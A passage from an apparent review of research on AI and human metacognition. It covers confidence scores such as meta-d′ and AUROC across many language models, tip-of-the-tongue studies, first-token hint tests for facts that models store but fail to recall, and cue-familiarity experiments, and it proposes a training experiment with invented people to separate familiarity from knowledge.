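The ratio removes most of the effect of difficulty, and Rahnev still recommends it as the default. It becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, so the task should not be too hard. It also needs plenty of data. With 50 trials per person, scores from two halves of the same data correlated at only 0.42 on average across the measures, but with 100 trials the correlation was 0.86. Even with 400 trials, people's ratios on different days agreed poorly (0.42).

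The ratio has a more basic limit for language models, because it requires a choice between two options. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) meets this requirement by having a model make a judgement and then rate its confidence. An open question such as "What is the capital of Finland?" offers no such choice. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that some testers treat right and wrong as if they were the two options. They then calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, so the ratio comes out near 1 regardless of how well the model monitors itself.

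Cacioli instead calculates what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known. The score is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. In the worked example, Model A scores 0.12 and Model B 0.02. The score works for any kind of question, but it does not show what an ideal observer could have achieved.

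### Mixing easy and hard questions

A test set that mixes easy and hard questions can make monitoring look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 geography questions and 25 of 50 chemistry questions right. It outputs "I know" for every geography question and "I don't know" for every chemistry question. Its hit rate is 45/70 = 0.64 and its false-alarm rate is 5/30 = 0.17, which give a d′ of 1.33 and an AUROC of 0.74. It scores higher than Model A, which has the same overall accuracy. But its judgement never varies within a subject, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either subject.

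*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) found this inflation in data from 31 people who judged the contrast of visual patterns. The original experimenters had adjusted the contrast throughout to keep people near 71% correct. Rahnev and Fleming compared scores from all 500 trials per person with scores from only the trials at the contrast that person saw most often. Task d′ was about the same, but using all the trials raised AUROC by 0.034 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ by 0.18, so using the ratio does not solve this problem.

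A tester should score each subject area separately as well as all of them together. Questions within a subject area still vary in difficulty, so the tester also needs a separate check of whether the model is only detecting which questions are hard for everyone.

### Few errors and faulty marking

Discrimination scores compare right answers with wrong ones, and an accurate model may make too few errors for a reliable comparison. Model B made 10 errors and said "I know" to 9 of them. If it had said "I know" to 8, its d′ would have been 1.17, higher than Model A's. If it had said "I know" to all 10, its d′ would have been infinitely negative without a statistical correction. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so the example shows how the scores work, but the same data would be weak evidence about two real models.

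Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, calculates how many errors a tester needs to show that a model is confident almost regardless of whether it is right. To show that the model is confident on more than 90% of its errors, she needs at least 35 errors, even if it is confident on every one. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 700 questions to make that many errors. The tester should therefore choose the number of questions based on how many errors she expects.

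Faulty marking can also change how models rank. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli first reported that among four small models, the least accurate had the most informative confidence and the most accurate had the least informative. But the automatic marker often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With corrected marking, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and it fell from first to third for how informative its confidence was. The link between lower accuracy and more informative confidence weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

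### Thirty-three models across six subjects

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, covering 33 models tested in March and April 2026. Each model received up to 1,500 questions, divided equally among six subject areas, from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The models gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in the same reply, so the study measured confidence in an answer rather than a feeling of knowing.

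Overall AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, about chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy did not determine AUROC. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 95.1% of questions correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.731.

| Subject area | Mean AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional (law, medicine, accounting) | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
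| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The top and bottom of this order are fairly reliable. Applied questions ranked first every time Cacioli resampled the data, although their lead over factual recall was not statistically significant. Models were least accurate on the applied questions, so the order does not simply reflect which subjects are easy.

Model rankings changed greatly from one subject to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest AUROC of all 33 models on applied questions (0.889) and the lowest on natural science (0.485), but it made only seven errors in science. Cacioli argues that the gap is not sampling noise because the 95% intervals do not overlap. The science interval is very narrow (0.470 to 0.497), probably because all seven errors received about the same high confidence. Resampling those errors can't show how confident the model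 would be when making others.

Cacioli also split the questions randomly in half. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.87 between halves, but the pattern of one model's scores across subjects correlated at only 0.16. The scores can therefore be used to rank models overall, but mostly not to identify which subjects a given model is stronger or weaker in.

AUROC can also improve from one version of a model to the next without better monitoring. It rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with confidence of at least 70, but its confidence barely fell on those it still got wrong. Claude Opus improved differently, from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of these high-confidence errors, but its confidence in the rest fell by about 8 points.

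One apparent failure came from the testing software, which filled in 50 whenever it could not find a confidence rating. This happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with these values and 0.800 without them, but the 0.800 is also uncertain because the remaining answers are not a random sample.

The results also depend on the threshold for counting an answer as confident. The typical model gave 91% of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. When Cacioli set the threshold at 50, 24 of the 33 models failed the screen because nearly all their answers counted as confident. With a threshold of 90, 28 passed. A tester should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the results.

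### Twenty models that could withdraw their answers

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* has models make a decision instead of giving a number. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six sets, each based on a type of psychology experiment, such as learning the meanings of invented words. After each answer, the model chose to keep or withdraw it. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. This equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate if keeping an answer counts as "I know".

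Across all the models in the first report, in April 2026, the scores for accuracy and monitoring had a correlation of 0.16, which suggests that they were nearly unrelated. The report nevertheless described the two rankings as largely inverted. GLM-5 came first for accuracy and ninth for monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th for accuracy and second for monitoring.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first for monitoring, with an average of 39 percentage points over five sets. Its scores ranged from 8 points on the learning questions to 93 on a set that included comparisons of numbers. It answered 97.7% of the 88 questions in that set correctly, so the score of 93 depends on about two errors. Because the average weights each set equally, those two errors count as much as all its errors in any other set.

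In a correction published in November, Cacioli dropped one set because of faulty marking and pooled the other 452 questions. Sonnet 4.6 then fell to fifth. The table shows seven of the models. It gives d′, calculated from the published rates, and the AUROC for stated confidence on MMLU for comparison.

| Model | Errors | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Difference | Phi | d′ | AUROC on MMLU |
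|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 80.7% | 40.4% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 87.5% | 60.7% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 71.1% | 44.6% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 96.7% | 71.9% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 99.3% | 80.0% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 99.8% | 86.4% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
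| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 97.4% | 85.7% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Haiku 4.5 leads on the difference between the rates, GLM-5 on phi and Gemini 2.5 Flash on d′. Haiku withdrew most of its errors, but also a fifth of its right answers. Gemini withdrew only four answers, three of them wrong, and kept 19 of its 22 errors. Its d′ depends heavily on the single right answer it withdrew, as withdrawing a second would have lowered d′ from 1.73 to 1.50. Reporting both rates lets users choose, since one who wants errors caught would prefer Haiku and one who needs to keep right answers might prefer Gemini.

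Unlike a model that is always confident, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers. It answered 98.7% of the questions correctly, then withdrew 95% of its right answers and all six of its wrong ones. Six wrong answers are too few to show whether its withdrawals followed its errors. An earlier analysis found that R1 kept its wrong answers and withdrew its right ones, but the software had recorded 71 refusals to answer as wrong answers that the model had kept.

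R1's numeric confidence ratings on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769, among the better results in the atlas. Gemma 3 12B passed the screen on the battery but was close to chance on MMLU. Across the 20 models in both studies, Cacioli found no correlation between AUROC on the battery and on MMLU. The studies used different questions and different forms of judgement, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the ranking.

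## Using partial recall and hints to tell failed retrieval from missing knowledge

Someone who gives a wrong answer or none may not know the fact, or may know it but be unable to retrieve it. A tester who scores feelings of knowing needs to tell these cases apart, because "I know this" is false in the first case and partly right in the second. Recognition tests help, but people can pick the right option by elimination. Psychologists also ask what a person who is stuck can still report about the missing word, or give her a small part of the word and see whether she can produce the rest.

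### What people know about a word they cannot produce

Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "ambergris", "nepotism" and "sampan". Students who knew the word, or had no idea, waited. Those who couldn't recall it but felt sure they knew it and were about to remember it raised their hands. They guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any related words that came to mind. The experimenter then read out the word, and these students marked whether it was the one they had been trying to recall.

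The students reported 360 of these tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill could score 233 of them, in which the student either recognised the word or eventually came up with the one she was looking for. The students guessed the number of syllables correctly 57% of the time. Brown and McNeill give the same figure for first letters, but the counts in their breakdown add up to 117 of 233, or 50%.

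The related words were also informative. Students searching for "sampan", a small boat used in Chinese and Japanese harbours, thought of "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong", which sound similar, and of "barge", "houseboat" and "junk", which are similar in meaning. Across all the definitions, 49% of the similar-sounding words began with the same letter as the target word, compared with 8% of the words similar in meaning.

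These figures lack a baseline, because someone who has never come across a word can still guess something about it. For example, most people would correctly guess that a new cancer drug's name has at least three syllables. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, use this example to separate knowledge of a class of words from knowledge of a particular word in it. They repeated the experiment with 56 English-speaking students in Jerusalem and 62 words, and made students guess even when they said they didn't know the word.

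| What the student reported | First letter right | Last letter right | Syllables right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the word | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| Was stuck, then recognised the word when she heard it | 35% | 47% | 65% |
| Was stuck, then recalled the word before hearing it | 79% | 53% | 92% |
| Was stuck, then rejected the word and named another, scored against her own word | 84% | 78% | 88% |
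| The same guesses, scored against the experimenter's word | 10% | 24% | 39% |

More than half of the success at counting syllables therefore doesn't depend on knowing the word. First letters are better evidence, since stuck students who later recognised the word got 35% right, compared with 10% for students who didn't know it. The last two rows show that a stuck person's guesses describe the word she is looking for, even when the experimenter wanted a different one. But she may have picked her word to fit the letters she had already written down. Such cases made up 72% of the states that Koriat and Lieblich could score, so they account for much of the high overall accuracy.

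Koriat and Lieblich found that even students who said "don't know" had some information about the particular word, beyond what they could infer from its class, so these students were not a perfect baseline either.

Someone might also report the first letter correctly because she has stored only part of the word. Brown and McNeill considered this possibility for "sextant", where a person might have stored only that the word has two syllables, starts with "s" and ends with "t". She would accept "sextant" on hearing it, but might equally accept an invented word such as "sekrant". Brown and McNeill never tested invented words, but they pointed out that students sometimes recalled the whole word without help, which a stored fragment could not explain.

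Recalling the word later without help is the clearest proof that a person knew it all along, and it is common. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people in laboratory studies found the word within a minute or two about half the time. In a diary study by Burke and colleagues, people eventually found it in 96% of cases, sometimes days later and sometimes by asking somebody. Yaniv and Meyer used a faster test, in which they showed people who were stuck a string of letters and asked whether it was a word. People responded more quickly when it was the word they had just failed to recall than when it was a control word.

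### Why a known word fails to come

Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991 that memory stores a word's meaning and sound separately. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the meaning is active, but a weak connection passes too little activation to the sound. This transmission deficit hypothesis predicts more of these states for words people have not used often or recently, and for older people, whose connections have weakened. In the diaries, younger adults recorded an average of 3.9 states in four weeks and older adults 6.6.

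If the weak point is the connection to the word's sound, supplying part of that sound should help. Experiments by several groups, including James and Burke (2000), support this. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work and describes the word's first sound as the most effective partial cue. Scientific American's *Explaining Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* reports that James and Burke trace the failure to weak connections among the sounds that make up the word.

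According to the blocking hypothesis, retrieval fails instead because a similar but wrong word comes to mind and keeps the right one out. In experiments by Jones, described in Alan Brown's review, each definition came with another word. People reported a tip-of-the-tongue state for 13% of definitions when that word sounded like the answer and for 7% when it was unrelated. The higher rate could mean that similar-sounding words blocked answers people would otherwise have recalled, or that they brought people partway to answers they would otherwise have said they didn't know.

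Both hypotheses explain why the word fails to come, but not why the person feels that it is close. Schwartz and Metcalfe distinguish the feeling from the failure, and Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. If people infer this feeling from clues, such as fragments that come to mind, a person could have it about a word she never learned, or be close to retrieving a word and feel nothing. A tester therefore has to measure the retrieval failure and the feeling separately.

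### A hint test for language models

A hint can show that a model has an answer it failed to give, provided the hint is too small to supply the answer by itself. The tester gives the hint by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The test has five steps.

1. Ask each question without a hint and note which answers are wrong. Leave out questions whose answer is a single token, because the hint would be the whole answer.
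2. Ask again with the first token of the right answer already in place.
3. Repeat this with a random token, with a plausible but wrong token, and with a neutral opening that gives nothing away.
4. Give the right token on the questions the model had answered correctly too, since a hint can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones.
5. Estimate how often the hint would let a model that lacks the fact guess the answer.

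The hint should match the way the model normally divides text into tokens. When Sok and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B only the first letter of the answer as a separate token, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Given "G" as a hint for "George Carlin", for instance, the model produced "Gore Vidal". When they let the model choose any token that began with the right letter, accuracy rose by 10.5 points.

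### What the first token repairs

Sok and colleagues ran this test on 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The models had to answer questions from memory, drawn from three English datasets of trivia and search queries. The results below are for answers of at least two tokens.

| Model | Wrong without a hint | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
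| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 10,554 of 12,411 | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

A one-token hint corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of the 16 models, and 20% to 40% in the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same proportion of them. Another language model marked the answers and could have favoured replies that began correctly. The researchers checked 200 of its marks by hand and found no wrong answers that it had accepted after a hint.

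The control hints did not help. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. The neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point. For the plausible wrong hint, Sok and colleagues used the wrong token to which the model assigned the highest probability. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% without a hint, 86.1% with the right token and 51.7% with the wrong one.

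These controls rule out the possibility that any prefilled token would help, but they do not show that the model knew the answers. A wrong first token makes the right answer almost impossible, so accuracy would fall whether or not the model knew the fact. A right first token excludes most wrong answers, so it would help even a model that was guessing. Someone who has never heard of the 1900 Olympics may well say "Paris" if told that the host city begins with "P".

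### Recovering an answer or guessing it

Sok and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the models were doing more than guessing. One is that the hint mostly corrected errors that the models could also correct without it. They had Llama 3.1 8B and 70B reason in writing before answering, took 16 samples per question, and counted a question as solved if any sample was right. This solved 77% of the errors that the hint corrected in the smaller model and 62% in the larger one, compared with 59% and 47% of all errors.

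The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because 16 samples also give the model many chances to guess correctly. Questions with few plausible answers are easier to guess, both over many attempts and from a hint, so the two methods could succeed on the same questions even if the model doesn't know the facts. The hint also corrected 27% of the errors that reasoning never corrected in the smaller model and 34% in the larger one, though some of these corrections may be lucky guesses.

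The crossed-cue test deals with guessing more directly. The researchers chose questions whose correct first token was not among those the model was likely to start with, and paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. They then gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. If the answers to two questions about cities start with "P" and "L", the model has to continue from each token on both questions. Each token is right once and wrong once, so a token that is easy to continue, such as "Leon" in "Leonardo", gives no advantage to the right answers.

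Before the hint, the model also had to give the two tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of 2.7 of each other. Its confidence in continuing from each token was measured by how much it concentrated its probability on a few next tokens. A model that used the hint only to narrow down its guesses should be equally confident after either token.

| Model | Questions | Changed its answer after the right token | Changed its answer after the wrong token | More confident after the right token |
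|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models changed their original answers about as often when given a wrong token as when given a right one, so a change of answer is not evidence of knowledge. Their confidence favoured the right token well above the 50% expected by chance, but the effect is modest. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and favoured either token equally often on the rest, it would need to recognise only 20% to produce Gemma's result and 33% to produce that of Llama 3.1 8B.

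Some of the preference may also come from general plausibility. The test used only seven broad types of answer, and a model that did not know the fact would still favour "Paris" over "London" for a question about a French city. When the researchers matched pairs more finely, for example cities with cities, the share of pairs in which Llama 3.1 8B's confidence favoured the right tokens fell only slightly, from 72.2% to 68.8%. The test therefore shows that the models hold some information about the right answer beyond its general type, but it can't show that a model knows the answer to any particular question.

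Even when a model holds such information, it has trouble using it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, then choose among the 36 answers using its own probabilities. At least one answer was right for 64.2% of questions, but the model chose a right one for only 52.2%, compared with 50.0% when it answered without a forced first character. When its original first character was wrong, it continued more confidently from the right character than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than from its original character only 40% of the time.

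That pattern resembles blocking, because a preferred wrong answer displaces the right one. But a student looking for "sextant" who thinks of "sextet" knows that is the wrong word and keeps searching, whereas the model outputs its wrong start as the answer.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for stored facts with a much larger hint. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and showed 13 models the original text, cut off just before the fact. The passages had a median length of about 100 words and did not contain the answer. The model either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task. It counted as recalled if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two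 in the direction of the text ("Where did Oasis play their first show?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first show there?").

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts directly. Letting a model reason before it answered recovered 40% to 65% of the facts it had stored but not recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those it had not stored. Extra chances to guess would not easily explain this difference.

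The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four recall tests. If a model passed every test 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would appear to store 96% of the facts and recall 41%, even though the two kinds of test were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the distortion should be smaller. GPT-5 still recalled only 82.9% of the facts it stored when the reverse questions were left out.

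Comparing facts with each other avoids much of this problem, because the same definitions apply to all of them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. The gap between popular and rare facts was thus much larger for recall than for storage. Similarly, the transmission deficit hypothesis holds that rare words are more likely to stick on the tip of the tongue. Nearly all the models also did worse on reverse questions, but not when the answer appeared among several options.

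*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) came closer to Brown and McNeill's procedure by giving models a description and asking for the name. Using three small models and 200 everyday objects, it compared each model's internal state after a description with its state after the object's name and after ten other names. In the middle layers, the state after the description was much closer to the state after the right name than expected by chance. Copying the states from a description into another prompt also made the right name more probable.

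Each model failed to name between 33 and 65 objects whose correct descriptions it could pick from four options. Cárdenas Piepereit matched some of these with similar objects that the model had named. Copying the states raised the probability of the right name less for the unnamed objects than for the named ones, but the states for the unnamed objects were not significantly further from the right name. This means that information about the name was weaker when naming failed, but still present.

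This is limited support for failed retrieval. There were only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model, and another method of reading the name from the internal state performed close to chance. Copying the states for a whole description also comes close to copying the description itself, and the advantage over copying the description of a closely related object was much smaller. Cárdenas Piepereit planned to test hints such as an initial letter or a first syllable, with wrong and random letters as controls, but did not run those tests.

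### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A first token can reveal much more of an answer than a first sound does. In the English questions that Sok and colleagues used, the first token averaged between three and four characters, and longer tokens helped more. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a one-character token raised accuracy by 8.1 points and a token of four or more characters raised it by 16.6. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the hint helped much less than in English. Testers should report results by hint length and give more weight to wrong answers that a one-character hint corrected.

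People can also recall fragments longer than a letter. Rubin (1975), in *Within word structure in the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, asked people who were stuck on a word to write down every letter they knew, and the letters tended to come in clusters that resembled meaningful parts of words. But these people produced the fragments themselves, whereas Sok and colleagues supplied the token. Asking a model, in a fresh context, for the first letter of an answer it had got wrong would be closer to partial recall. The tester would need a baseline like Koriat and Lieblich's, because first letters are partly predictable from the type of answer.

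The transmission deficit hypothesis also assumes separate stages for retrieving a word's meaning and its form, and, as Cárdenas Piepereit points out, a language model has no separate stage for form. A person with a word on the tip of her tongue knows what she means but is missing the word's sound. A model that answers "London" instead of "Paris" has produced the wrong city, rather than finding the right city and losing its name. Sok and colleagues call the human state a motivating analogy without claiming a shared mechanism, and Calderon and colleagues don't claim that models use human-like processes either.

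None of the three studies asked a model whether it felt close to an answer, which is the most important gap for metamemory. Sok and colleagues found that the spread of the model's probabilities over the first token predicted whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83. The hint also corrected 66% of errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and 30% when it had ranked below the thousandth. But the researchers measured the spread and rank themselves rather than asking the model, and a model's stated judgements may not reflect them.

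The hint test could serve as the criterion test in the missing experiment. After a wrong answer, the tester would tell the model it was wrong and ask whether it could give the right answer if it saw the beginning. She would then supply the first token of the right answer in a fresh context and check how well the model had predicted which errors the hint would correct. She would need to compare predictions among questions with the same type of answer and the same length of hint, because otherwise a model could score well just by predicting success wherever the answer is easy to guess.

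## Testing whether familiarity with the question drives the judgement

Suppose someone asks an opera-goer who composed *Lakmé*. She can't recall the name but feels that she knows it, because she has seen the title in programmes for years. The feeling will often be right, since people who know a title tend to know something about the work. But it could be just as strong if she had never learned the composer's name.

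The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that the familiarity of a question's terms produces a quick preliminary feeling of knowing, which helps a person decide how to go about answering. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes this cue-familiarity account.

The account predicts that making a question's terms more familiar will raise the judgement, even if the person learns nothing about the answer.

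### Making the words of a question familiar

Reder tested this prediction in 1987 and 1988 by priming words, which means presenting them in advance to make them more familiar later. People first estimated the frequency of words, some of which then appeared in general-knowledge questions. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that people had higher preliminary feelings of knowing for questions with primed words, but their chances of recalling or recognising the answers did not rise to match.

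Reder also found evidence that people make this quick judgement without being told to. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes a comparison from the 1987 work. One group simply answered each question, while another first reported whether they would search their memory or work the answer out, and then answered. The first group took as long to answer as the second took to report the choice and answer combined, as one would expect if the first group also made the choice before answering.

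People can similarly judge that they don't know something because the question is unfamiliar. In two sets of experiments that Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite, experimenters raised the familiarity of questions whose answers people did not know. People then took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed to know the answer.

### Recombining arithmetic problems

With general-knowledge questions, an experimenter can't control what people learned before the experiment. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) avoided this by using arithmetic problems that were new to most people, such as 23 × 27. People saw the problems repeatedly and gradually learned some of the answers.

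Each time a problem appeared, participants had 0.85 seconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct, prompt retrieval earned by far the most points, so participants had a reason to choose it whenever they thought they knew the answer.

In the second experiment, people practised 18 problems over 200 trials. Half the problems used multiplication and half used an invented operation called "sharp", written #. Reder and Ritter also showed them problems that combined a practised pair of numbers with the other operation. Someone who had practised 23 × 27 might see 23 # 27, which she had never solved. People chose to retrieve the answer as often for these problems as for the practised ones. How often the two numbers had appeared together predicted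 the choice better than whether people knew the answer.

People's choices were usually right on the problems they had practised. Practice made a problem more familiar and also taught its answer, so familiarity was a good guide to knowledge until the experimenters separated the two.

The mistakes have another possible explanation. A person who sees 23 # 27 might misread it as 23 × 27, begin to retrieve 621, and base her judgement on that wrong answer rather than on the familiarity of the problem.

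Schunn and colleagues tested this by making some problems familiar without giving people much practice at answering them. They analysed data from 20 of the 25 students and graduates they recruited. Each participant saw each of 16 problems between 7 and 28 times. For four of these problems, the screen went blank immediately after the participant's choice about five times in seven, so the participant neither gave nor saw an answer. Participants knew the answers to 9.6% of these rarely answered problems, compared with 25.9% of the others.

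Seeing a problem without answering it still made people more willing to retrieve. Among the rarely answered problems, each additional presentation raised the odds of choosing to retrieve by about 14%, after allowing for how often the person had answered the problem. Answering a problem more often lowered the odds, which is hard to explain if people were responding to an early glimpse of an answer. Additional presentations also did not make people faster at giving the correct answer.

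Schunn and colleagues also found that people chose to retrieve equally often for the two kinds of problem when they had spent the same total time on them. This is weaker evidence because calculating an answer took several seconds and choosing took less than one, so when total time was equal, the time spent on answers was roughly equal too. In a second experiment, familiarity gained 24 hours earlier still predicted people's choices.

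### How familiarity could produce a judgement

If retrieving an answer is quick, it is not obvious why people would judge whether they can retrieve it before trying. Schunn and colleagues offer an explanation in a computer model of memory called SAC ("source of activation confusion"), a network with separate nodes for numbers, operations, whole problems and answers.

1. When 23 × 27 appears, the nodes for 23, × and 27 become active.
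2. Activation spreads from them to every problem that contains them. The node for 23 × 27 receives activation from all three.
3. The model adds this activation to each problem's resting level, which is higher for problems the person has seen often or recently.
4. The most active problem node determines the judgement.
5. Activation can then spread to the answer.

The probability of choosing to retrieve is

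P = N((A − T) / σ),

where A is the activation of that problem node, T is the person's threshold, σ is the spread (45 in the model), and N converts the result into a proportion using the standard bell curve. At the threshold, the probability is 50%. When activation is 45 units above it, the probability is 84%.

In this model, the judgement needs no extra work because it comes from activation that retrieval requires anyway. The model also explains why changing the operation fooled people. Each operation is linked to many problems and divides its activation among them, so × adds little to any one problem. When 23 # 27 appears, 23 × 27 still gets most of its usual activation from the two numbers, which haven't changed.

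SAC accounted for 85% of the variation in how often individuals chose to retrieve in Reder and Ritter's second experiment. A rival model, in which people simply became more willing to retrieve as the session went on, accounted for 71%. But SAC still accounted for 54% when the researchers shuffled each person's predictions among that person's trials, so much of its fit came from the individual thresholds.

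### Strengthening the cue or the answer

A stricter test changes the question and the answer separately. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) did this in four experiments in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. The first two used word pairs, in which people must recall the second word (the target) when given the first (the cue).

The experimenters had people rate how pleasant half of the cue words were, to make those words more familiar. They also had people generate some of the targets instead of reading them, which usually improves memory for them.

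| Change | Effect on recall | Effect on feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the cue for pleasantness | None | Higher |
| Generating the target | Higher | None |

This is close to the opposite of what direct access predicts, though the second row is weaker evidence than the first. People judged only the targets they could not recall, so a target dropped out of the analysis if generating it made it memorable enough to recall. The generated targets that remained may therefore have been little stronger in memory than the unrecalled targets that people had only read. The rise after cue priming doesn't have this problem, because priming left recall unchanged.

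The third experiment used general-knowledge questions and gave a less clear result. People were primed after they had tried to recall the answer, and priming either the cue or the target raised their feeling of knowing. Priming the target may have had this effect because people who had just failed to answer a question recognised the answer when they saw it in another task. Schwartz and Metcalfe ran a fourth experiment to correct difficulties with the third, and found that priming the cue again raised the judgements but priming the target had no effect.

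Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) made the cue more familiar in a way that can also make the answer harder to recall. People learned two lists of word pairs, and some cues appeared in both. For example, someone might learn "pond–nurse" from the first list and "pond–candle" from the second, and "nurse" could then interfere with recalling "candle". Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that people who failed to recall a word from the second list had a stronger feeling of knowing if its cue had also appeared in the first. Repeating the target words did not strengthen that feeling.

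But priming may change more than familiarity. In one of the 1993 experiments, people with primed cues gave more answers, both right and wrong. Koriat and Levy-Sadot also cite a 1985 study by Brown and Bradley, in which people judged whether they would recognise the capital of a US state. Seeing other cities in that state beforehand raised their judgements. The cities could have made the state more familiar, but they could also have supplied possible answers. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore proposed that familiarity acts first and that what comes to mind during the search matters mainly when familiarity is high.

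### Testing a language model for the same error

A language model could make the same mistake as the opera-goer. Its training text may mention one person thousands of times without giving her birthplace, and mention another only a few times but give his birthplace every time. If the model judges by how familiar the name is, it will tend to output "I know" for the first person and "I don't know" for the second.

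A tester who can train the model can control both how often it sees a name and whether it learns the fact.

1. Invent a set of people and give each a birthplace.
2. Write training texts that mention half of the names often and half rarely. Within each half, include the birthplaces of some people and leave out the others. State each included birthplace the same number of times, whether the name is frequent or rare.
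3. Train a copy of the model on the texts.
4. Ask for each person's birthplace. In a separate context, ask whether the model knows it.
5. Check that accuracy depends on whether the texts included the birthplace and not on how often they mentioned the name. Then compare the judgements.

| Name in the training texts | Birthplace in the texts | Judgement if it follows knowledge | Judgement if it follows familiarity |
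|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Yes | "I know" | "I know" |
| Frequent | No | "I don't know" | "I know" |
| Rare | Yes | "I know" | "I don't know" |
| Rare | No | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish the explanations. An ordinary set of trivia questions contains mostly cases like the first and last rows, because the more often texts mention a person, the more facts about her they tend to include. A model could therefore score well on such a set by judging from the name alone.

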